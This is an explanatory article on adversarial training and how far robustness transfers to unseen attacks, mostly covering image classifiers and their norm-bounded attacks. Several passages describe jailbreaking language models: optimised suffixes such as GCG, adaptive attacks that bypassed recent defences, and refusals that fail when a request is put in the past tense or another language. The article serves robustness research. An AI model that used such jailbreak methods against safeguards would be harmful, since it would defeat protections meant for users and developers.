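# Does Adversarial Training Protect Against Attacks It Was Not Trained On?

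## What adversarial training is and what makes an attack unseen

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model resistant to manipulated inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters inputs to cause errors, producing adversarial examples, and the training procedure adjusts the model until it handles them correctly. The method developed in image classification after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a change too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers have since used it on Go programs and on language models, where the attacker usually wants the model to produce text that developers trained it to refuse to write.

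Developers have to choose an attack to train on, but an attacker can use a different one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. Much of the value of adversarial training therefore depends on transfer of robustness, which is the robustness a model gains against one attack by training on another. An attack absent from training is an unseen attack, but attacks can be unseen in several unrelated ways, and a model that withstands one kind may fail against another.

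### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, still give it as the common formulation:

```
min over θ of  E(x,y) [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and E is the average over the data. The loss L grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. S contains every change δ that the attacker may make, and the altered inputs x + δ together form the perturbation set. The inner maximisation is the problem of attacking the model, which means finding the change that raises the current model's loss the most on a given input. The outer minimisation is the problem of finding weights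 that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack algorithm approximates it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the permitted region and repeats one step:

```
x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L ) ]
```

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. (The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss.) The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves anything outside the permitted region back to its edge. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 units each, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. They limited the total change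 in each value to 8 units, so a value of 100 could end up anywhere between 92 and 108.

After attacking an image, the training procedure computes the gradient again, this time with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss on that image under its correct label. It then attacks the next batch of images using the updated weights. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since neural networks are not smooth in the required sense and PGD finds only approximate worst cases. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

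A model with low loss for every δ in S would resist every attack within S, whatever algorithm the attacker used. Training against PGD gives the weaker result of low loss at the points PGD finds.

### Norms and budgets

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For images, the limit on the change is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in some norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L∞ and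 0.5 for L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Both budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same.

Each of these two budgets allows changes that exceed the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. An attacker with the L∞ budget may shift all of them by 8/255, a change with a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget may shift a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ budget.

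| Change to the image | L∞ size | L2 size | Within L∞ budget of 8/255 | Within L2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |

The sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Even perfect robustness on one of them would leave part of the other uncovered.

### Measuring robustness

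Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, it should count only inputs that no permitted change can make the model misclassify, but computing that is intractable, so researchers run particular attacks and report the accuracy that remains. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at the L∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the 98 RobustBench models for the same dataset and budget and reports a mean of 53.44% under AutoAttack, with 75.28% for the best.

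Studies of language models mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong or harmful output. What counts as an attempt varies. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), each attacking prompt gets five tries at the model. Results can also depend on how a study decides whether a reply is harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven models and found that the ranking of the models changed with the way of judging success.

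An attack may also fail because the attack is weak, not because the model is robust. The best-known example is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points usefully toward them, so gradient-based attacks such as PGD fail to find them. A defence can cause this by inserting a step that has no proper gradient, or by randomising its inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the last one partly. They also listed symptoms of masking, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attacker without gradients doing better than one with them. Another symptom is a success rate that levels off below 100% even with an unlimited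 perturbation budget, when every attack should succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a newer image defence whose original evaluation missed heavy masking that two existing tests would have revealed.

Athalye and colleagues judged that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not depend on gradient masking. However, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, models trained against L∞ attacks learned to mask the gradients that attacks in other norms rely on. This is more worrying for questions of transfer, because an L2 attack may fail against such a model even if the protection has not transferred. Careful studies therefore also include attacks that use no gradients.

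A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against that defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 published defences that adaptive attacks have broken, and predicts that this will happen less often to language-model defences because attacking large models takes so many resources. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

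### Adapting the scheme to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output it was trained to refuse. A defended image classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly. For jailbreaks, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content whichever prompt the attacker tries. The perturbation set has no natural boundary, because the altered prompt need not stay close to any original or even keep its meaning. *Position* (2025) argues that this makes adversarial problems for language models less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than the older image problems.

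Adversarial training for language models is still a min-max problem. The inner attack raises the probability of a harmful response, and the outer update lowers that probability and raises the probability of a refusal. A model that refused everything would do very well on this loss, so training also includes ordinary requests on which the model should behave as before.

The inner attack can take different forms. One is an optimised suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) that an algorithm appends to the request and keeps revising. According to *MixAT* (2025), each revision should make the malicious response more likely. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's own gradients to choose the tokens. Prompt-level attacks rephrase the whole request.

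Tokens are discrete, though, so an algorithm cannot move a word slightly along a gradient. It has to search for an attack, and repeating the search at every training step takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) therefore perturbed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens. Gradient steps work there much as they do on pixels, and they take orders of magnitude less computation than the search. This method, called continuous adversarial training, trains the model on inputs that no user could type, so any protection it gives against real prompts has to transfer from attacks on embeddings.

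In language models, the budget may be a radius around the embeddings or the length of the suffix. Hu and colleagues removed the radius and limited the attack only by its number of steps.

### Five ways for an attack to be unseen

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish the attack space, the set of altered inputs available to the attacker, from the attack procedure, the algorithm that searches that set. This distinction helps because "a new attack" in the literature may mean a new attack space, a new procedure, or just a longer run of the old procedure.

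The mildest kind of unseen attack differs from the training attack only in having a larger budget or more optimisation steps. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of PGD in 2017 scored 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Extra steps search the same set of inputs more thoroughly, whereas a larger budget adds inputs that training never covered. Their model of handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply soon after the test budget passed the training budget. For suffix attacks, the corresponding change is a longer suffix. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues, who found that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes of quadratically greater length.

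An attack can also be unseen because it searches the same perturbation set with a different algorithm. In principle this should make no difference to a robust model, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a model robust to PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. Their CIFAR-10 results supported this fairly well, as the model had 46.8% accuracy against an attack that maximised a different loss function. If a model fails such a test, the attack used in training missed adversarial examples inside the set, perhaps because of gradient masking. Passing the test does not show whether the model is robust to inputs outside the set.

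In much of the image literature, an unforeseen attack is one from a different perturbation set than the one used in training. Researchers train a model on L∞ changes, for example, and then test it on L2 changes, rotations or simulated fog. Kang and colleagues require only that the defender did not know the attack and that a human would see the true label as unchanged. There is no general reason to expect robustness to transfer between perturbation sets, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that for one simple classification task, no model can be robust to both small L∞ changes and small L1 changes. In language models, going from suffixes to rephrased requests also changes the perturbation set.

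An attacker can also combine perturbations that the defender knows separately. Tramèr and Boneh study attacks that split the perturbation budget between two types of change. For linear classifiers, mixing two norms is no stronger than choosing the better of the two for each image. Mixing L∞ noise with a small rotation, however, can be stronger than using either alone, so a model trained on both types may still face an attack it has not seen.

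The last case covers natural inputs that fall outside the training distribution and were not optimised against the model. Hu and colleagues observe that a language model may refuse a complex optimised attack string, then comply when the same request arrives in the past tense or in another language. In the min-max formula, the average E should run over all the prompts people might write, but training averages over a finite list, and the inner attack searches only near each item on it. A better inner attack therefore does not help with prompts far from every item. Hu and colleagues treat this error as separate from the error caused by a weak inner attack, and it calls for broader data.

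A test attack is often new in more than one respect. A past-tense request to a model trained on suffixes is a natural input and also comes from a different perturbation set, so the test result does not show which difference mattered.

### Two comparisons

Robust accuracy against an unseen attack shows how much adversarial training helped only when compared with that of the same network trained without it. Suppose a classifier trained on L∞ attacks keeps 60% robust accuracy against an attack it was not trained on. If the same network without adversarial training keeps 58%, the attack is weak and the training contributed almost nothing, but if it keeps 5%, the gain is large. Kang and colleagues ran into this problem with an attack that warps the image. A classifier trained on L2 changes seemed to resist small distortions well, but larger ones showed that the robustness had not transferred.

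Comparison with a normally trained network also shows that adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel finds that CIFAR-10 classifiers with L∞ training are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on these images than normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and complains that papers on robust models rarely report this baseline.

A gain over a normally trained network doesn't show how close a model is to the best achievable robustness. Robust accuracy of 30% may be nearly the best anyone can achieve against a severe attack, or it may be far below that. A model trained directly on the test attack provides a reference point. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) builds this comparison into a competitiveness ratio, which is 100 times the model's accuracy under an attack divided by the best accuracy that any model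 reaches under it. Kang and colleagues used a similar score in 2019 on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. Against L2 attacks, a normally trained network scored 17.2 and one trained on L∞ attacks scored 73.6, where 100 is the best accuracy achieved by training on L2 attacks. L∞ training therefore provided about three quarters of the robustness attainable by training on L2 attacks directly.

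Such a ceiling is only an estimate, because it is based on the best results from adversarial training so far, and better ones may be possible. Estimating it also takes a lot of compute, because each test attack needs its own training runs.

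## Training on one perturbation norm and testing on others

An L∞ attacker makes a very small change to every pixel value, while an L1 attacker can change a few values a lot. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both on one simple task, which shows why resisting one attacker conflicts with resisting the other. They then measured how much of this conflict appears in photographs.

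### A task with one strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

```
x0          = y with probability p0, otherwise −y
x1, ..., xd = independent normal draws with mean yη and variance 1
η           = α / √d
```

The number x0 is called a strong feature because it is large and usually equals the label, while the others are weak features, each almost pure noise. If d = 10,000, α = 2 and p0 = 0.95, then η is 0.02, so the mean of a weak feature differs between the classes by only 0.04, while its standard deviation is 1. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100. Its sign therefore gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

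Theorem 1 concerns an L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.04, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2. For every classifier, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least 1/2. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 has an average error of 1/2, so no classifier can do better than that one. Tramèr and Boneh call two such perturbation types mutually exclusive.

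One simple attack of each kind is enough for the proof. The L∞ attacker subtracts 0.04 · y from every weak feature. For an input of class +1, this moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, its mean in class −1. The L1 attacker uses the whole budget to reverse the sign of x0. An input of class +1 after the L∞ attack then has the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the L1 attack, because in both the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak features look like class −1. A classifier cannot tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped.

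Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature looks like +1 and the weak ones like −1, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then:

```
accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½ (1 + p − q)
accuracy under the L1 attack = ½ (1 + q − p)
```

The two accuracies sum to 1 for any p and q. An attacker who picks the worst permitted change for each input can only lower them.

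The table shows this calculation for three classifiers under worst-case attacks. The first uses only the sign of x0, and the second uses only the sign of the weak features' sum. The third combines the sign of x0 with the sum itself, using the weights that maximize accuracy on unaltered inputs.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under L∞ attack | Error under L1 attack | Average of the two attacks |
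|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Weak features only | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| Both combined | 0.8% | 90.2% | 10.5% | 50.3% |

The L∞ attacker can change each feature by 0.04, which is too little to reverse a strong feature of size 1. The L1 attacker's budget of 2 is always enough to reverse it. For the weak features, the L∞ attacker can shift the sum by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, moving its mean from 200 to −200, while the L1 attacker can shift it by only 2. Combining the strong and weak features gives the best accuracy on unaltered inputs but does not improve average accuracy under attack.

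The bound covers every function from inputs to labels, so a larger network or more training data could not overcome it. The same argument works for any pair of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, except L2, which pairs with itself. But the argument depends on the attackers' budgets, because the L∞ attacker needs the full 2η to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other.

Photographs may not have this structure. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They hypothesize that networks rely on superficial statistics of images, and that these statistics share some of the distribution's properties. They trained networks to test how far the trade-off carries over to real data.

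### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Ordinary PGD makes a poor L1 attack because its steepest step changes only one pixel value at a time, so they designed an attack that changes many values at once, choosing those with the largest gradients. When the share of values changed per step stayed constant during training, the network overfitted to that version of the attack and did not become robust to L1 changes in general. They therefore drew the share at random each time.

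They also trained networks on both attacks together, in two ways. In "max" training, they attacked each image with both methods and trained on the result with the higher loss. In "avg" training, they trained on both results. The union column below counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
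| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The normally trained network has no robustness to either attack, so any robustness a single-attack network has to the other norm comes from transfer. Transfer is stronger from L1 to L∞ than the reverse. Training on L1 gives 53.4 points of robustness to L∞ attacks, about three quarters of the 71.0 points from training on L∞ directly. Training on L∞ gives 16.4 points of robustness to L1 attacks, about one quarter of the 66.2 points from training on L1 directly.

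Theorem 1 does not predict this asymmetry, and how much robustness transfers depends on the budgets. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) used a smaller network and larger budgets, 8/255 for L∞ and 12 for L1. L1 training provided 46% of the attainable L∞ robustness, and L∞ training provided 11% of the attainable L1 robustness. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained network had 0.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks.

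Transfer also depends on the quality of the training attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on an L1 version of PGD. It kept 69.1% accuracy against that attack but only 7.9% against a wider set of L1 attacks. The network had not really learned to resist L1 changes, so it had no robustness to transfer to L∞ attacks, against which its accuracy was 0.2%.

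A single network cannot be expected to beat the specialist in either norm, so its accuracy on the union should be at most 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' accuracies (71.0% and 66.2%). Max training is 5.1 points below that limit. In the artificial task, the conflict between the norms destroys all useful robustness, so CIFAR-10 seems to have only a little of that conflict at these budgets.

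The two attacks also succeed on mostly the same images. The max-trained network fails on 34.3% of images under L∞ attack and on 37.5% under L1 attack. If these were different images, 71.8% would fail under at least one attack, but only 38.9% do. Most images are therefore robust to both attacks or to neither, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly under any perturbation. Both the max-trained and the avg-trained networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so they had enough capacity to resist both attacks on images they had seen. The trade-off appeared only on new images. The proposed explanation is that the networks memorise more because they fail to find features that survive both attacks.

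### Rotations and combined attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also looked at small rotations and translations. In the artificial task, they model these as an attacker who can swap the strong feature into one of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this by ignoring those positions and relying on the remaining weak features, but L∞ noise can reverse those features. By Theorem 2, any single classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For N = 49, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, that minimum is about 42.5%, even though a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%.

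On CIFAR-10, robustness barely transferred in either direction between L∞ noise and shifts of up to 3 pixels with rotations of up to 30 degrees. L∞ training raised accuracy against shifts and rotations from 5.9% to about 9%. Training on shifts and rotations gave about 83% accuracy against them but 0.0% against L∞ noise. Max training on both attacks reached 65.7% on their union, again about 5 points below the ceiling, which was 71.0% here. So one network can learn to resist two attacks even when training on either one gives little or no protection against the other.

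Robustness to the union of two perturbation types does not guarantee robustness to affine attacks, which split the budget between them. Under attacks that combined rotation and translation with L∞ noise, the max-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and the max-trained MNIST network's from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Mixing L∞ and L1 noise did less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits the result that mixing two norms adds nothing against linear classifiers, since networks are close to linear near an image. The result does not always hold for non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh construct a counterexample from their artificial task, with an L∞ budget of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3. An attacker who can choose either norm but not mix them cannot erase all the evidence, and a suitable non-linear classifier keeps its error at or below 35%. An attacker who mixes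 them can use two thirds of the L∞ budget to set the means of the weak features to zero and one third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the class, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Later evidence suggests that mixed norms deserve more attention than the three-point drop implies. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) combines gradients from several norms in one attack and reports that this attack beats every single-norm attack against networks trained on multiple norms.

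### Masked gradients on handwritten digits

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used three norms, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. Their L∞-trained network, which masks its gradients, kept 78.1% accuracy against L2 PGD attacks, compared with 74.7% for the L2-trained network. The L∞-trained network kept only 14.0% against an attack that uses the network's decisions instead of its gradients. It classified 11.3% of images correctly under every L2 attack tried, compared with 8.5% for a normally trained network, so hardly any robustness had transferred.

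They traced the illusion to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that output zero until a pixel value exceeds about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black background with a value of 0, and an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push them past the threshold. An L2 or L1 attack can push a few of them well past it. But the filters' output is constant below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no indication of which pixels to change.

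The networks trained on all three norms also learned to mask gradients. Max training reached 52.4% accuracy on the union, far below the ceiling of 71.8%, partly because the L1 and L2 attacks used in training failed to find adversarial examples that existed. The network could therefore lower its loss without becoming robust to those examples.

### Methods for training on several norms

Maini and colleagues argued that max training runs its attacks in isolation. Each one searches its own region, although the attacker may use all three. Their multi steepest descent builds a single attack instead. At every step it computes three candidate moves from the same gradient:

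- the L∞ move is the sign step of ordinary PGD
- the L2 move follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length
- the L1 move changes only a few values, those with the largest gradients

It projects each candidate back into its own perturbation set, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there. An L1 step may therefore follow an L∞ step in the same perturbation.

With CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for L∞, L2 and L1, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% accuracy on the union, against 40.6% for avg training and 34.9% for max training. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, against 42.1% for max. It was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of its hyperparameter settings gave more than 50% robust accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for max training gave more than 40%. Maini and colleagues found fewer threshold filters in their MNIST network, which may explain why gradient-free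 attacks did less damage to it. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the two norms and budgets of Tramèr and Boneh, accuracy on the union rose from 61.1% to 63.2%, closing about two of the five points between max training and the ceiling.

Croce and Hein later compared the methods using newer attacks, all on a ResNet-18, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The last row of the table shows a method that *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested on the same architecture and budgets.

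| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT (Croce and Hein) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
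| RAMP (Jiang and Singh) | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Here multi steepest descent no longer beats max training, so its large lead in the original experiments was probably due to max training's poor results there. All the methods do far better than training on one norm, and the best are about 4 points below the ceiling of 48.1%. Union accuracy doesn't fully reflect the losses on individual norms. Max training is 11 points less accurate against L1 attacks than the model trained only on L1, but this barely affects the union because accuracy against L∞ attacks is lower anyway.

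E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training) trains each batch on either an L∞ or an L1 attack, never an L2 attack. Croce and Hein derive its L2 robustness from geometry. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if neither the L∞ region nor the L1 region around an image crosses it, no line segment between the two regions crosses it either. The classifier is therefore robust on their convex hull, which is the two regions plus everything between them. With the CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the two regions alone has a radius of about 0.22, while the largest inside the hull has a radius of about 0.61, which covers the L2 budget of 0.5.

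The prediction held up well even though neural networks are not linear. E-AT reached 66.4% against L2 attacks, nearly the 68.7% of the network trained on them. Croce and Hein also varied the two training budgets so that the hull always implied the same L2 radius, while the radius implied by the two regions alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks had similar L2 robustness, as the hull argument predicts. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget to 1.5, which is outside the hull, E-AT fell to 25.5% against L2 attacks, while max training, which trains on them, kept 35.7%. For norms, geometry gives a usable estimate of how far robustness will transfer to an attack absent from training.

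Croce and Hein also found that briefly fine-tuning an existing network with E-AT can make it robust to several norms. Three epochs, or passes through the training data, raised a large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy on the union of three norms from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its L∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points, to about 54%. Fine-tuning on L1 attacks alone raised L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2% but nearly halved L∞ accuracy, from 65.6% to 33.9%.

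RAMP tries to limit this loss. It makes an L∞ and an L1 version of each training image. If the network classifies the L∞ version correctly, RAMP adds a penalty that pulls the prediction on the L1 version toward the prediction on the L∞ version. It also runs ordinary training alongside and keeps the parts of that weight update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial one. On the large network that Croce and Hein had fine-tuned, RAMP reached 53.3% on the union, against 51.6% for E-AT in the same comparison. The gain was smaller for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, where RAMP reached 44.6% against 44.0% for max training, with a spread between runs of about 0.6 points.

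There is no sign in these large networks that the trade-off disappears with size. After three epochs of E-AT, union accuracy was 88% of the original L∞ accuracy for a ResNet-18, 85% for a ResNet-50, 82% for a larger wide residual network and 78% for the largest. The decline may not be due to size, because the networks also differed in their original training and data, and three epochs may be too few for the bigger ones. Even so, the more robust networks lost more when they had to cover all three norms.

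Recent papers report further small improvements. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) uses the fact that separately trained networks can often be joined by a path of weights along which the loss stays low, and reports better results than E-AT. *Generalist++* (2025) compares a meta-learning method with max-style training, E-AT and RAMP, but its "union" is the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy. This average can be high even if one of the two accuracies is low, so its figures are not comparable with those above. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on the statistics of a network's weights to the RAMP procedure and reports the highest union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets. Its multi-norm tests cover only the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

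### Attacks outside the three norms

Better union accuracy shows that a network can learn to resist several attacks at once, but it is little evidence of how the network will handle an attack it was not trained on. Maini and colleagues explored training on two norms and testing on the third, but only in an appendix. Croce and Hein tested their networks on eight attacks that none of the training had used. Three alter a few pixels, a patch or the frame of the image. The other five optimise fog, snow, a striped noise pattern, elastic warping or JPEG compression against the network.

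| Training | Mean accuracy over the eight attacks | Images that withstood all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| L2 | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| L1 | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Max | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Training on several norms (E-AT) nearly doubled the share of images classified correctly under every attack, mainly by improving on the single-norm networks' worst results. E-AT clearly beat all three of those networks only on frames and JPEG compression, and on the other six attacks it did no better than the best of them. Against changes to a few pixels, for example, it scored 39.5%, close to the 40.9% of the L1-trained network and far above the 7.3% of the L∞-trained one. Most of that advantage over the L∞-trained network presumably comes from the L1 part of E-AT's training. Despite the general gain, E-AT did worse than the normally trained network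 on fog, with 34.8% accuracy compared with 47.3%.

Jiang and Singh ran a similar test with six attacks. RAMP withstood all six on 26.1% of images, max training on 24.4%, E-AT on 21.9% and the best single-norm network, which was trained on L∞, on 19.1%. In Croce and Hein's test, the best single-norm network was the one trained on L1. Their test included patches and frames, which Jiang and Singh's did not, so the ranking of training norms may depend on which unseen attacks a study includes.

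The broadest comparison is *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023), which tested 16 defences against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types include norm-bounded noise, spatial distortions, colour shifts and JPEG compression. The benchmark groups defences by whether the developer knew all, some or none of the test attacks. Average robustness had improved over earlier defences, but every defence, including those trained on several norms, did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks.

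## The ImageNet-UA benchmark of attacks withheld from training

ImageNet-UA tests image classifiers on attacks that developers should keep out of training. Kang and colleagues introduced it in 2019, when most papers on defences tested only L∞ or L2 attacks, usually the same ones used in training. Maximilian Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 with different attacks and a different score, so results from the two versions cannot be compared.

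### Scores relative to a model trained on the test attack

The 2019 version has eight attacks and uses ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Developers may train on the L∞ and L2 attacks but must keep the other six for testing. One of the six is an L1 attack. The other five are Elastic (warping), JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (striped noise), the same kinds that Croce and Hein later used. The JPEG attack alters the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format stores, instead of the pixels. Optimising these distortions against the network makes them much harder for it to handle than random versions. Optimised snowflakes, for example, are fainter than random ones but cause more errors.

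The score compares a network with one trained on the test attack. To set this reference point, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks, covering all eight attacks at a range of budgets. The adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy against attack A at size ε that any network trained on A achieved. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a network compares its own accuracy, Acc, with this figure over six sizes of the attack:

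```
UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε1) + ... + Acc(A, ε6) ] / [ ATA(A, ε1) + ... + ATA(A, ε6) ]

mUAR   = average of UAR(A) over L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor
```

The ATA averages 74.9% over the six sizes against Fog and 59.4% against JPEG, so an average accuracy of 50% gives a UAR of 67 against Fog and 84 against JPEG.

The formula divides one sum by another instead of averaging six ratios. This matters at the largest sizes, where even a network trained on the attack may fail. At the largest JPEG size the ATA is only 1.1%, so a network that happened to get 2.2% would score 200 there, and that one ratio would dominate the average.

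The range of sizes also affects the result. At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack classifies the altered images almost as well as unaltered ones. At the largest, either such a network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people. Kang and colleagues then chose six sizes within this range so that each attack would be about as hard as the L∞ attack.

### How a larger L∞ budget reduces transfer

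The table gives the scores of networks trained on L∞ and L2 attacks. Budgets use a 0 to 255 pixel scale, so an L∞ budget of 8 is the usual 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | UAR against L∞ | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, budget 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
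| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
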